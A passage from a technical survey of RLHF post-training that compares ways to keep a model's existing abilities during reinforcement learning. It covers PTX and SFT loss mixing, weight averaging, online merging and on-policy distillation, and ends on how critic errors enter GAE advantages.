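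The loss was meant to help the model retain this valuable data and avoid overfitting to the limited set of tasks in the run. According to the report, it substantially improved generalisation across domains. The description gives no coefficient, dataset size or comparison without the loss, so we cannot tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the choice of data.

The PTX loss has a bigger role in Kimi K2 than the pretraining mix had in InstructGPT. Kimi K2's method has no critic and minimises the average of

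$$\Big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt and $\tau$ is a constant. The log-ratio compares the policy with the one that generated the current responses, not with a frozen reference model, so it does not limit the total change over many rounds. The PTX loss is the only part of the published method that ties the policy to something fixed.

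The formula also affects the weight of the PTX loss. At the start of a round, when the log-ratio is zero, the gradient of the squared term is

$$-2\tau\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Halving $\tau$ therefore halves the reinforcement-learning gradient and doubles the relative strength of the PTX loss, even if its coefficient stays the same.

The policy can memorise a small supervised set, a risk that hardly arises with pretraining text. A run with InstructGPT's length and data ratio would repeat each of 10,000 hand-picked examples about 200 times. Once the policy has memorised the examples, their supervised gradient is close to zero and has almost no effect, so the wider ability they represent can decline unnoticed.

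One remedy is a much lower data ratio. With one supervised example for every eight episodes, a run of 256,000 episodes would use each of the 10,000 examples only about three times. Developers can also hold back some examples of the same kind. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the held-back ones, the model is memorising.

It is unclear how common such a loss still is in 2026. The reinforcement-learning objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has no supervised term, and the report's section on reinforcement learning does not mention a PTX loss. The penalty in the objective again uses only the policy that generated the responses as its reference. The section does not explain the change, but one possible reason is that the rewards now cover more of what the model does, including vision tasks, chat, programming and search.

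Third-party notes on the next model, *Kimi K3*, describe a different recipe. After SFT, the developers use reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models for different domains and levels of effort, then train a single model on its own responses with all nine as teachers. It is unclear from the notes whether any stage includes a PTX loss, and other developers may use different methods.

### The policy's own correct responses

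A supervised loss doesn't need outside text. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on mathematics problems, using a program to mark each answer right or wrong. Correct answers can be very rare on hard problems, and the researchers wanted the model to learn more from each one. They added an SFT loss on the correct responses in each batch:

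$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \mu L_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad L_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{correct}}} \sum_{\text{correct tokens}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of tokens in correct responses, and the weight $\mu$ was 0.1. The PPO loss averages over all $N$ tokens in the batch. On fresh responses, the extra loss therefore has the same effect as adding $\mu N / N_{\text{correct}}$ to the advantage of every token in a correct response:

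| Share of tokens in correct responses | Added to their advantage |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 |

The boost is largest when correct answers are scarcest, even though the coefficient never changes.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the full method scored 60%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, compared with 54% without the extra loss. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60% or 61%, so the difference is probably not just chance, although Yue and colleagues do not report repeated runs without the loss. Other parts mattered more. Leaving out value pretraining, a form of critic warm-up, cut the score to 11%.

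This is good evidence that the loss helps a model learn a task, but it provides little protection for anything else. Take a single prompt and ignore differences in length. The average gradient over correct responses is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})} = \nabla \log P(\text{correct}).$$

The extra loss raises the probability of a correct answer, which training on the reward already does. If no training prompt asks for French, no correct response will contain any, so the loss will not train the policy on French. Like the PPO gradient, the loss cannot restore a skill that the policy has stopped using.

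A developer who wants protection could collect the model's own correct responses to a wide range of prompts before reinforcement learning and keep training on them during it. Because these responses are in the model's own style, they should disturb the policy less than text from elsewhere.

During reinforcement learning, a policy can stop solving problems that it solved earlier in the run, even on the tasks being trained. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked success on individual test problems and found that replay, which means bringing earlier material back into training, reduced the forgetting that models had not recovered from. This held for mathematics and programming in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured forgetting within the subject being trained, so it does not show how well replay would protect an unrelated ability.

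### An SFT loss as a guard against reward errors

Besides protecting abilities, an SFT loss may stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2024) gives a mathematical argument for this.

Many reward models fit the same human comparisons about equally well. Their scores are mostly similar for familiar responses and different for unusual ones. For example, they might all score a familiar response near 1 but score an unusual one anywhere from −2 to 4. If the developers happen to train a reward model that gives the unusual response a 3, the policy will learn to write it.

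Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward model:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_D(r) \Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline policy. $L_D(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the human comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The minimum selects a reward model that scores the policy's responses low relative to the baseline's, while $L_D$ keeps it consistent with the comparisons. In the example, the unusual response would get a score near −2, and the policy would keep producing the familiar one.

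An SFT loss appears once the maximum and the minimum change places. For any fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, the form given earlier for the optimum of the RLHF objective. Rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

For this policy, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is simply $\beta \log Z(x)$. The same quantity appears in $r(x,y_0)$ and cancels. Apart from a constant, the problem becomes

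$$\min_r \Big\{ -\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_r(y_0 \mid x)\big] + L_D(r) \Big\}.$$

The first term is an SFT loss on the baseline responses, with weight $\eta\beta$. The second term is the DPO loss when the reward is written in terms of $\pi_r$. Making the baseline responses more likely is therefore equivalent to being pessimistic about all other responses.

To swap the maximum and minimum, the derivation needs conditions on the set of possible reward models, such as convexity. It also needs a policy flexible enough to represent every $\pi_r$. For the pessimism to lead to a good policy, people's choices must follow the logistic model used to train reward models, and the set must contain a reward that describes their preferences. The comparisons must also cover the kind of responses that a good policy would give, because pessimism otherwise penalizes those responses too.

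PPO also differs from this setting because its reward model is frozen. There is no minimum over $r$, so the mathematical equivalence no longer holds. Adding an SFT loss to PPO still pulls the policy towards familiar responses, which should make reward errors harder to exploit.

The argument also favours supervised data that answers the *training prompts*, as the baseline responses do. Demonstrations or responses from the SFT model would qualify, but random web pages would not. This fits the poor ratings of InstructGPT models trained with the pretraining mix but no KL penalty. Protecting other abilities and guarding against reward errors may require text from different sources.

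### Weights that change during training

The mixing coefficient is constant in all these examples, but several newer methods change the balance as the model learns. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, which makes it natural to shift weight between the two within a single objective. Most of the newer methods use demonstrations to teach reasoning, usually with GRPO rather than PPO.

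Lv and colleagues proposed Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which switches between the two losses separately for each question. The model attempts the question eight times. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model trains on a demonstration with the SFT loss. Otherwise it trains on its own attempts with a variant of GRPO. The threshold was 0 for Qwen models, so a question triggered SFT only if every attempt failed, and 2/8 for Llama. The chance of getting SFT on a question therefore falls quickly as the model improves:

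| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of SFT, threshold 0 | Chance of SFT, threshold 2/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 96% |
| 30% | 6% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% |

The zero threshold makes sense because the model can't learn from a question through GRPO when all eight attempts fail. The attempts all have the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The model can still learn from a demonstration.

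Lv and colleagues reported these average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY is an earlier method that mixes expert solutions into GRPO's groups of responses.

| Model | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.5 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.9 | 34.0 | not reported | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.6 | not reported | 13.2 | 18.2 |

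They also claim that HPT reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Their evidence is that, out of 500 problems, the HPT model solved 58 that the GRPO model missed, and missed only 15 that the GRPO model solved. But this compares two trained models, and measuring forgetting requires counting the problems that a model could solve before training but not afterwards.

Another method, CHORD, combines SFT and reinforcement learning in a single loss. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), it uses a dynamic overall weight and scales each token's loss by uncertainty.

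One way to set the overall weight is to write the loss as $(1-\mu)L_{\text{RL}} + \mu L_{\text{SFT}}$ and lower $\mu$ during training. The model then shifts from mostly imitating experts to mostly learning from its own attempts.

For the token weight, one can multiply each demonstration token's loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's current probability for that token. This is largest at 50%, where the policy is most uncertain. If the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the push on the token's logit changes as follows:

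| Policy's probability for the token | Ordinary push | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The weight prevents large changes towards text to which the policy assigns very low probability, which is useful when experts write in an unfamiliar style. The same weight would be a poor choice for protecting old abilities, because if reinforcement learning has cut the probability of a French word to 1%, the weighted loss pushes it back up with only about a hundredth of the usual strength.

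Limozin and colleagues list several other signals that control the balance:

| Method | What controls the balance |
|---|---|
| SuperRL | reinforcement learning if any attempt is correct, otherwise SFT |
| SRFT | the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are |
| SASR | a signal based on KL divergence |
| RED | changes in entropy, and accuracy on the samples |
| ReLIFT | alternating phases, with SFT on problems that the model fails to solve |

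Rules based on success at the training task are also badly timed for protecting the model's existing abilities. HPT reduces the weight of supervised data as the model improves, but abilities that the reward doesn't measure can keep declining throughout a run, as they did in InstructGPT's longer runs. A protective rule would monitor the loss on held-out text that represents these abilities and raise the mixing coefficient when that loss rises.

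### Faulty baselines in comparisons of mixed training

The standard alternative to mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning is to finish SFT first. Limozin and colleagues found that several papers compared their mixed methods with SFT models weakened by software bugs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into micro-batches and add up their gradients before taking a step. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser state in CPU memory instead of GPU memory, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimiser. With eight micro-batches per step, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect. The bug dates from September 2024 and affected several training tools built on DeepSpeed, including OpenRLHF.

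OpenRLHF also combined losses incorrectly, by averaging the mini-batch averages even when the mini-batches had different lengths. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but averaging the two averages gives 1.5, because it gives far too much weight to the tokens in the short mini-batch.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each fix separately and with both together, and measured its average score on six benchmarks:

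| SFT program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the loss average fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent program | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with. SRFT's SFT baseline scored low because of poor settings, with a tenth of the usual learning rate and twice the usual batch size. Better settings raised its average from 48.3 to 53.8.

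With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by GRPO beat every mixed method on mathematics:

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
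| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

The scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, and the Llama versions used a different prompt format. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each. LUFFY's paper reports a higher score of 50.1 on the first set of tests, which is well below 57.0.

HPT's advantage over the standard pipeline disappears in this comparison. Lv and colleagues had reported 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO, on the same model and six benchmarks. They did not describe their SFT setup in detail, so Limozin and colleagues could only assume it had the same bugs.

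With only 50 steps of GRPO instead of 500, the standard pipeline still scored 55.6 on mathematics and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY. Doing SFT first helps because GRPO needs some correct answers to learn from. After SFT, the Llama model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps.

These results provide little evidence about whether mixing protects against forgetting, because the demonstrations taught new mathematics and nobody compared old abilities before and after training. PPO-ptx already follows the order that did best here, since it starts from an SFT model. Limozin and colleagues note that mixing might still help after proper SFT, which none of the papers they examined had tested.

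The closest thing to a test of preservation is the average over three benchmarks outside mathematics, where SRFT did best with 62.5. That lead is doubtful because SRFT's code was not public, and Lv and colleagues' own version scored 36.8 on graduate-level science questions, compared with the 46.4 originally reported.

Scores on such benchmarks can also rise for reasons unrelated to preservation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.9 before training and 81.6 after HPT. Training on mathematics problems can hardly have taught it that much science. It more likely learned to answer in the expected form, and a gain that large could hide substantial forgetting.

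The DeepSpeed bug could have affected PPO-ptx more directly. If a program with the bug treated the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient as two micro-batches, in that order, the pretraining gradient would never reach the optimiser. The run would then be ordinary PPO, whatever the mixing coefficient. DeepSpeed has since adopted a fix. In older runs, one sign of the bug would be that changing the coefficient had no effect.

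## Other ways to keep abilities, compared with mixing

A supervised gradient protects an ability only if the developers have text that demonstrates it, and processing that text slows every update. Several other methods need no old training data. Some limit how far the weights move during RLHF, some combine the old weights with the new ones, and one restores lost abilities in a later stage.

### Moving the weights less

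*Early stopping* means saving copies of the policy during training and keeping one from before the other abilities have fallen too far. It needs no extra training, but the developers must test the abilities they want to keep, and they lose any reward that later updates would have added. One stopping point may not suit every ability. In the main runs by Lin and colleagues, common-sense scores were still rising after translation had started to get worse.

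A *weight penalty* lowers the objective as the weights move away from their values before RLHF. Like the distance penalty in the earlier toy example, it holds back every weight, including those the old abilities don't depend on.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000. The correction responds to only 16 directions in the layer's input, so it has fewer ways to damage old abilities. But LoRA doesn't limit the size of the correction, and an old ability may use those 16 directions.

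The rank LoRA needs depends on which layers it is applied to. When Lin and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers, they needed a rank of 512 to get a reasonable reward. When they included the attention layers, a rank of 16 was enough. They also note that LoRA may earn more reward in PPO than training all the weights, because their models trained the second way often collapsed before reaching their best performance.

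### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Weight averaging happens after training has finished. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the old model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the RLHF model. Developers can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training.

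The toy example shows that a point in between can be a good compromise. Training on reward alone moved the two numbers from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Halfway, at (0.25, 0.25), the model has 75% of the reward gain and only 25% of the ability loss.

Averaging still can't reach (1, 0), where mixing ended with full reward and no ability loss, because that point isn't on the line between the two models. So mixing should, in principle, do better.

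Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data is public. They first ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off and kept the highest-scoring responses. They then tested most of the other remedies by adding each one while retraining the starting model on those responses.

Five remedies used no pretraining data: early stopping, weight penalties, LoRA, averaging, and a penalty on differences between the outputs of the old and new models. All five reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. In separate PPO runs, it also did much better than raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.2.

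The sixth remedy was *experience replay*, another name for mixing in pretraining text. The alignment data had 400 million tokens, and the researchers added between a quarter and four times as much random pretraining text. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data. They put the share at about 0.03%, although four times 400 million tokens is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion total. More random text might not help much, since a random sample contains the same small proportion of translations as the whole. Choosing text that shows the abilities at risk might help more.

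The comparison also does not directly test PPO-ptx. The replay runs used supervised training on a fixed set of responses, and the weight of the replayed text depended only on its amount. InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples per response and a large mixing coefficient, so it probably weighted pretraining text much more heavily.

### A separate ratio for each group of layers

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified classifier that recognises things by many features, each of which sometimes fails. Suppose two models solve similar tasks with $n$ features each, of which they share $n_o$. Their average is then as accurate as a single model with

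$$\frac{2n^2}{n + n_o}$$

features. With 20 features each and none in common, the average performs like a model with 40. If they share all 20, averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the tasks have no answers in common.

Even tasks as different as chatting and translating both need good representations of words, which the early layers of a network provide, so averaging should help most in those layers. The researchers divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the test scores. They saw the same effect in models trained with PPO and DPO.

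Their adaptive method gives each group its own ratio. It keeps the mean of the three ratios at a chosen $\alpha$ and searches for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had the RLHF model answer its training prompts and picked about 2,000 responses from the 5,000 with the highest rewards. They then adjusted the three ratios to make those responses as likely as possible. With six or nine groups instead of three, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell, which suggests the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

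Fitting the ratios to one old ability doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers chose 26 separate ratios using reading-comprehension data, the model did poorly on common sense.

They also tested the adaptive method on two public 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through DPO:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | French to English (BLEU) |
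|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with adaptive averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with adaptive averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. Without scores for the same models before DPO, it is impossible to tell how much of the lost ability came back.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change from alignment training. In the toy example, it would keep just 36% of the reward gain, so it is surprising that the win rates didn't fall. Testing a range of ratios is better than copying this one.

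### Merging at every optimiser step

Averaging finished models can only produce something between them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, tried to combine the old and new training directions at every step instead. Let $\tau$ be the total change that SFT made to the pretrained weights, and let $\Delta_t$ be the step that the optimiser proposes during alignment training. Their OnDARE method updates the policy by

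$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,M(\Delta_t) + \alpha\,M(\tau),$$

where $M$ keeps a random fraction of the entries and sets the rest to zero. A variant, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries. If the two changes to a weight have opposite signs, it uses only the larger one.

This method is merging only in a loose sense. The researchers first tried to merge the whole policy with the SFT model at each step, but training was unstable. Their final version pushes the weights further in the direction SFT moved them, wherever the policy is, instead of pulling them back towards the SFT model.

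Lu and colleagues trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs and used 14 benchmarks. Twelve measured abilities in seven categories: mathematics, programming, instruction following, reading, knowledge, acting as an agent, and avoiding unwanted switches between languages. The other two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, used GPT-4 to judge chat responses. The table shows the change in average ability score, followed by the change in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with DPO using the ordinary AdamW optimiser:

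| Method | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned KL penalty | +0.4, +0.02 | +0.1, +0.08 | +1.0, −1.02 |
| LoRA | −0.1, −0.23 | +0.2, −0.33 | +0.6, −0.16 |
| Averaging once, after training | +0.2, −0.96 | −0.2, −1.65 | −1.2, +0.02 |
| OnTIES | +0.3, +0.12 | +0.5, +0.91 | 0.0, +0.84 |
| OnDARE | +0.5, +0.05 | +1.1, +0.28 | +1.3, +1.57 |

OnDARE improved both measures on all three models, while simple averaging did much worse than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. However, ordinary DPO had reduced the models' abilities very little, so there was little to recover. The smallest model's average ability score stayed at 41.8, and the other two models' averages rose from 57.3 to 58.4 and from 57.7 to 58.0. Scores did fall in some categories, such as reading in the smallest model, which fell from 52.2 to 50.8.

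Much of OnDARE's gain came from one category, avoiding language switches. On Llama 3, the score in that category rose by 6.6 points, while the average gain over the other six was about 0.5 points.

It is also unclear how much the SFT direction contributes. The best $\alpha$ in a test on the smallest model was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and 1,000 steps at that setting add at most 0.05% of the original SFT change. The random mask may matter more, since it also makes the average update smaller. With $\alpha = 0$, OnDARE is much like ChildTuning, an older method that gained less than OnDARE on the smallest model and on Llama 3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper lists an average gain of 2.5 for ChildTuning, but ChildTuning's seven category scores average to a loss of 0.5.

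The researchers also varied how often they merged, from every 5 steps to every 200. Less frequent merging lowered MT-Bench scores substantially but had a smaller effect on the ability scores, so frequent merging seems to help reward more than it prevents forgetting. The method needs memory for another set of weight changes as large as the model. It did not always help with other losses. With the IPO loss, the average ability score was 57.0 with OnDARE and 58.1 with AdamW. Lu and colleagues expect the method to work with PPO but did not test this.

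### Distillation on the policy's own samples

In *on-policy distillation*, a model learns from a teacher's judgement of text that the model itself has written. The teacher can be an earlier copy of the same model that still has the lost ability. For each token, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. One update works like this:

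1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. The program computes the advantages and treats them as constants.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient step raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others.

If the policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is 1.10. If the policy gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.30. The average advantage over the policy's own choices at one position is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, so training brings the policy closer to the teacher.

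This is the log-ratio from the KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference and no reward model score. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out that a program with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change. The important difference is that developers can choose new prompts, so a distillation stage can consist entirely of translation requests.

Because every token gets its own advantage, the policy gets much more detailed feedback than it would from one score per response. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began this wrong approach, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

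Like PPO, the method has trouble restoring a behavior that the policy has almost stopped producing, because the policy rarely samples it. The method may therefore need a short supervised stage on teacher-written text first.

### How much ability distillation restored

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which made it worse at following instructions. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts.

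| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. But mixing in chat data had already prevented most of the loss, since the model trained only on documents lost 40 points. The table has no result for distilling that model. Mixing alone didn't keep the original score at any proportion of chat data. LoRA didn't keep it either, and the model trained with it learned less about the company.

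Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, started from larger losses. They used models that had become worse at general tasks after SFT on role-playing or medicine. The original model was the teacher for general prompts, while a frozen copy of the specialised model was the teacher for specialist ones. These are the averages over 13 general benchmarks:

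| Specialisation | Before | After SFT | After standard distillation | After their improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 56.9 | 41.1 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Medicine | 59.5 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 55.9 |

Standard distillation recovered 69% of the loss in the first case but only 19% in the second. The medical model's IFEval score had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0. Standard distillation left it at 48.1, while the improved version raised it to 71.5. The improved version samples some responses at a higher temperature, which makes unusual tokens more common, and keeps those with strong positive advantages. It also filters out updates that lower the probability of tokens that are plausible under the teacher or raise the probability of implausible ones. In tests on the role-playing model, most of the improvement in general ability came from the unusual responses, not the filter.

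Both specialised models performed about as well on their specialist tasks as they had after SFT, or better. A developer could repair an RLHF model in the same way, using the SFT model as the teacher for translation and a frozen copy of the RLHF model as the teacher for chat. But none of these experiments started with a model damaged by PPO with a learned reward model.

Developers of large models already use such a stage. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained in successive stages, each of which could weaken what earlier ones had taught. The developers had removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage so that the reward would rise faster. At the end, they distilled the model, using the final checkpoints of earlier SFT and reinforcement-learning stages as teachers and taking prompts from the teachers' own training sets. They needed only one response per prompt because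 the advantage comes from the teacher, not from comparing a group of responses. The report says this final stage quickly recovers earlier skills, but its description of the method includes no scores from before and after it.

The survey *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as another example, in which several specialist teachers replace a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a different approach in MAI-Thinking-1, a June 2026 model whose developers combined specialists through SFT on the specialists' responses.

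Checkpoints from the middle of a run can also serve as teachers. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), earlier checkpoints solved many tasks that the best checkpoint no longer solved. Distilling from them improved overall performance in all five domains tested, but it did not fully recover the lost abilities, and performance on some tasks got worse.

### Distillation can also cause forgetting

A distilled model can match its teacher on the training tasks while losing ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, then used these copies as teachers for the original model. The distilled models reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier benchmarks. On harder competition problems, they scored an average of 8.6 points below the original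 model, while the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

The teachers' own forgetting was not the only cause, because the distilled models still ended up 3 points below the original on the harder problems when the researchers used the larger and generally stronger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The forgetting disappeared only when they combined a more capable teacher with broader training data. Adding replay meant to preserve the original model's behaviour improved results on five of eight benchmarks outside the training tasks, but slightly lowered them on the tasks being taught. Distillation therefore has the same weakness as mixing, since the prompts have to cover the abilities developers want to keep.

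Researchers disagree about whether training on the model's own samples is what limits forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SFT on a teacher's responses caused more forgetting than on-policy distillation from the same teacher. Thinking Machines Lab found that even SFT on a model's own earlier responses made it worse at following instructions. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the direction of the KL divergence mattered, as a version with the opposite direction scored below the original model on both benchmarks.

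*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied these factors separately and found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. This could explain some of the earlier results, because two methods with the same learning rate may still change the weights by very different amounts. A fair comparison should tune the learning rate for each method.

### The methods side by side

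Most of these results come from training methods other than PPO, and the experiments use different models and tests, so the comparison below is approximate.

| Method | Data needed | Extra compute | Effect on reward | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | tests of the abilities at risk | only the tests | loses later gains | weak: usually worse than averaging in one study |
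| LoRA | none | none; uses less memory | often slightly lower, but may prevent collapse in PPO | mixed: reduced forgetting in some experiments, failed in others |
| Weight averaging | tests to choose the ratio | almost none | usually lower | moderate: Lin and colleagues tested it with PPO, but Lu and colleagues found little benefit with DPO |
| Separate ratios for layers | about 2,000 responses from the RLHF model | a short fit of three numbers | same or slightly higher | limited: small gains from one research group |
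| Merging at every step | the pretrained and SFT weights | memory for another set of weight changes | slightly higher | limited: no PPO tests and little lost ability to recover |
| On-policy distillation | prompts that cover the ability, and a teacher that still has it | a separate training stage | unknown after PPO; specialist skills survived in other settings | moderate: several measured recoveries, mostly partial |
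| Mixing in pretraining text | text that shows the ability | InstructGPT's training took twice as long | slightly lower | moderate: tested directly with PPO, but on GPT-3 models |

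## How errors in the critic reach the policy

Mixing and its alternatives protect abilities that the reward does not measure, but they do not correct errors in the critic. How these errors harm the policy depends on $\lambda$.

### Critic error inside the advantage

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true value of a state, meaning the average reward that the current policy would go on to receive from it. Write the critic's prediction as $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, where $e$ is the error. Putting this into the GAE sum and collecting terms gives

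$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}_t^{\text{perfect}} - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \cdots\big],$$

where $\hat{A}_t^{\text{perfect}}$ is the estimate that a perfect critic would have given.

At $\lambda = 1$ the bracketed term disappears, leaving only the error $-e(s_t)$. This error depends on the text so far and not on the token the policy chooses next, so, like any baseline, it adds nothing to the expected gradient.

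The error still adds noise. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. The push on A's logit depends on which token the policy samples:

| Critic's prediction | Push if it samples A | Push if it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The average update is the same, but with the bad critic, an update based on a single sample of A makes the better token less likely.

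When $\lambda < 1$, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions after the chosen token. Errors in these predictions can depend on which token was chosen, so they do not cancel, and they bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

A $\lambda$ that looks close to 1 can still leave the critic in charge. For a token with $n$ tokens left, counting itself, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{n-1}$ in the advantage:

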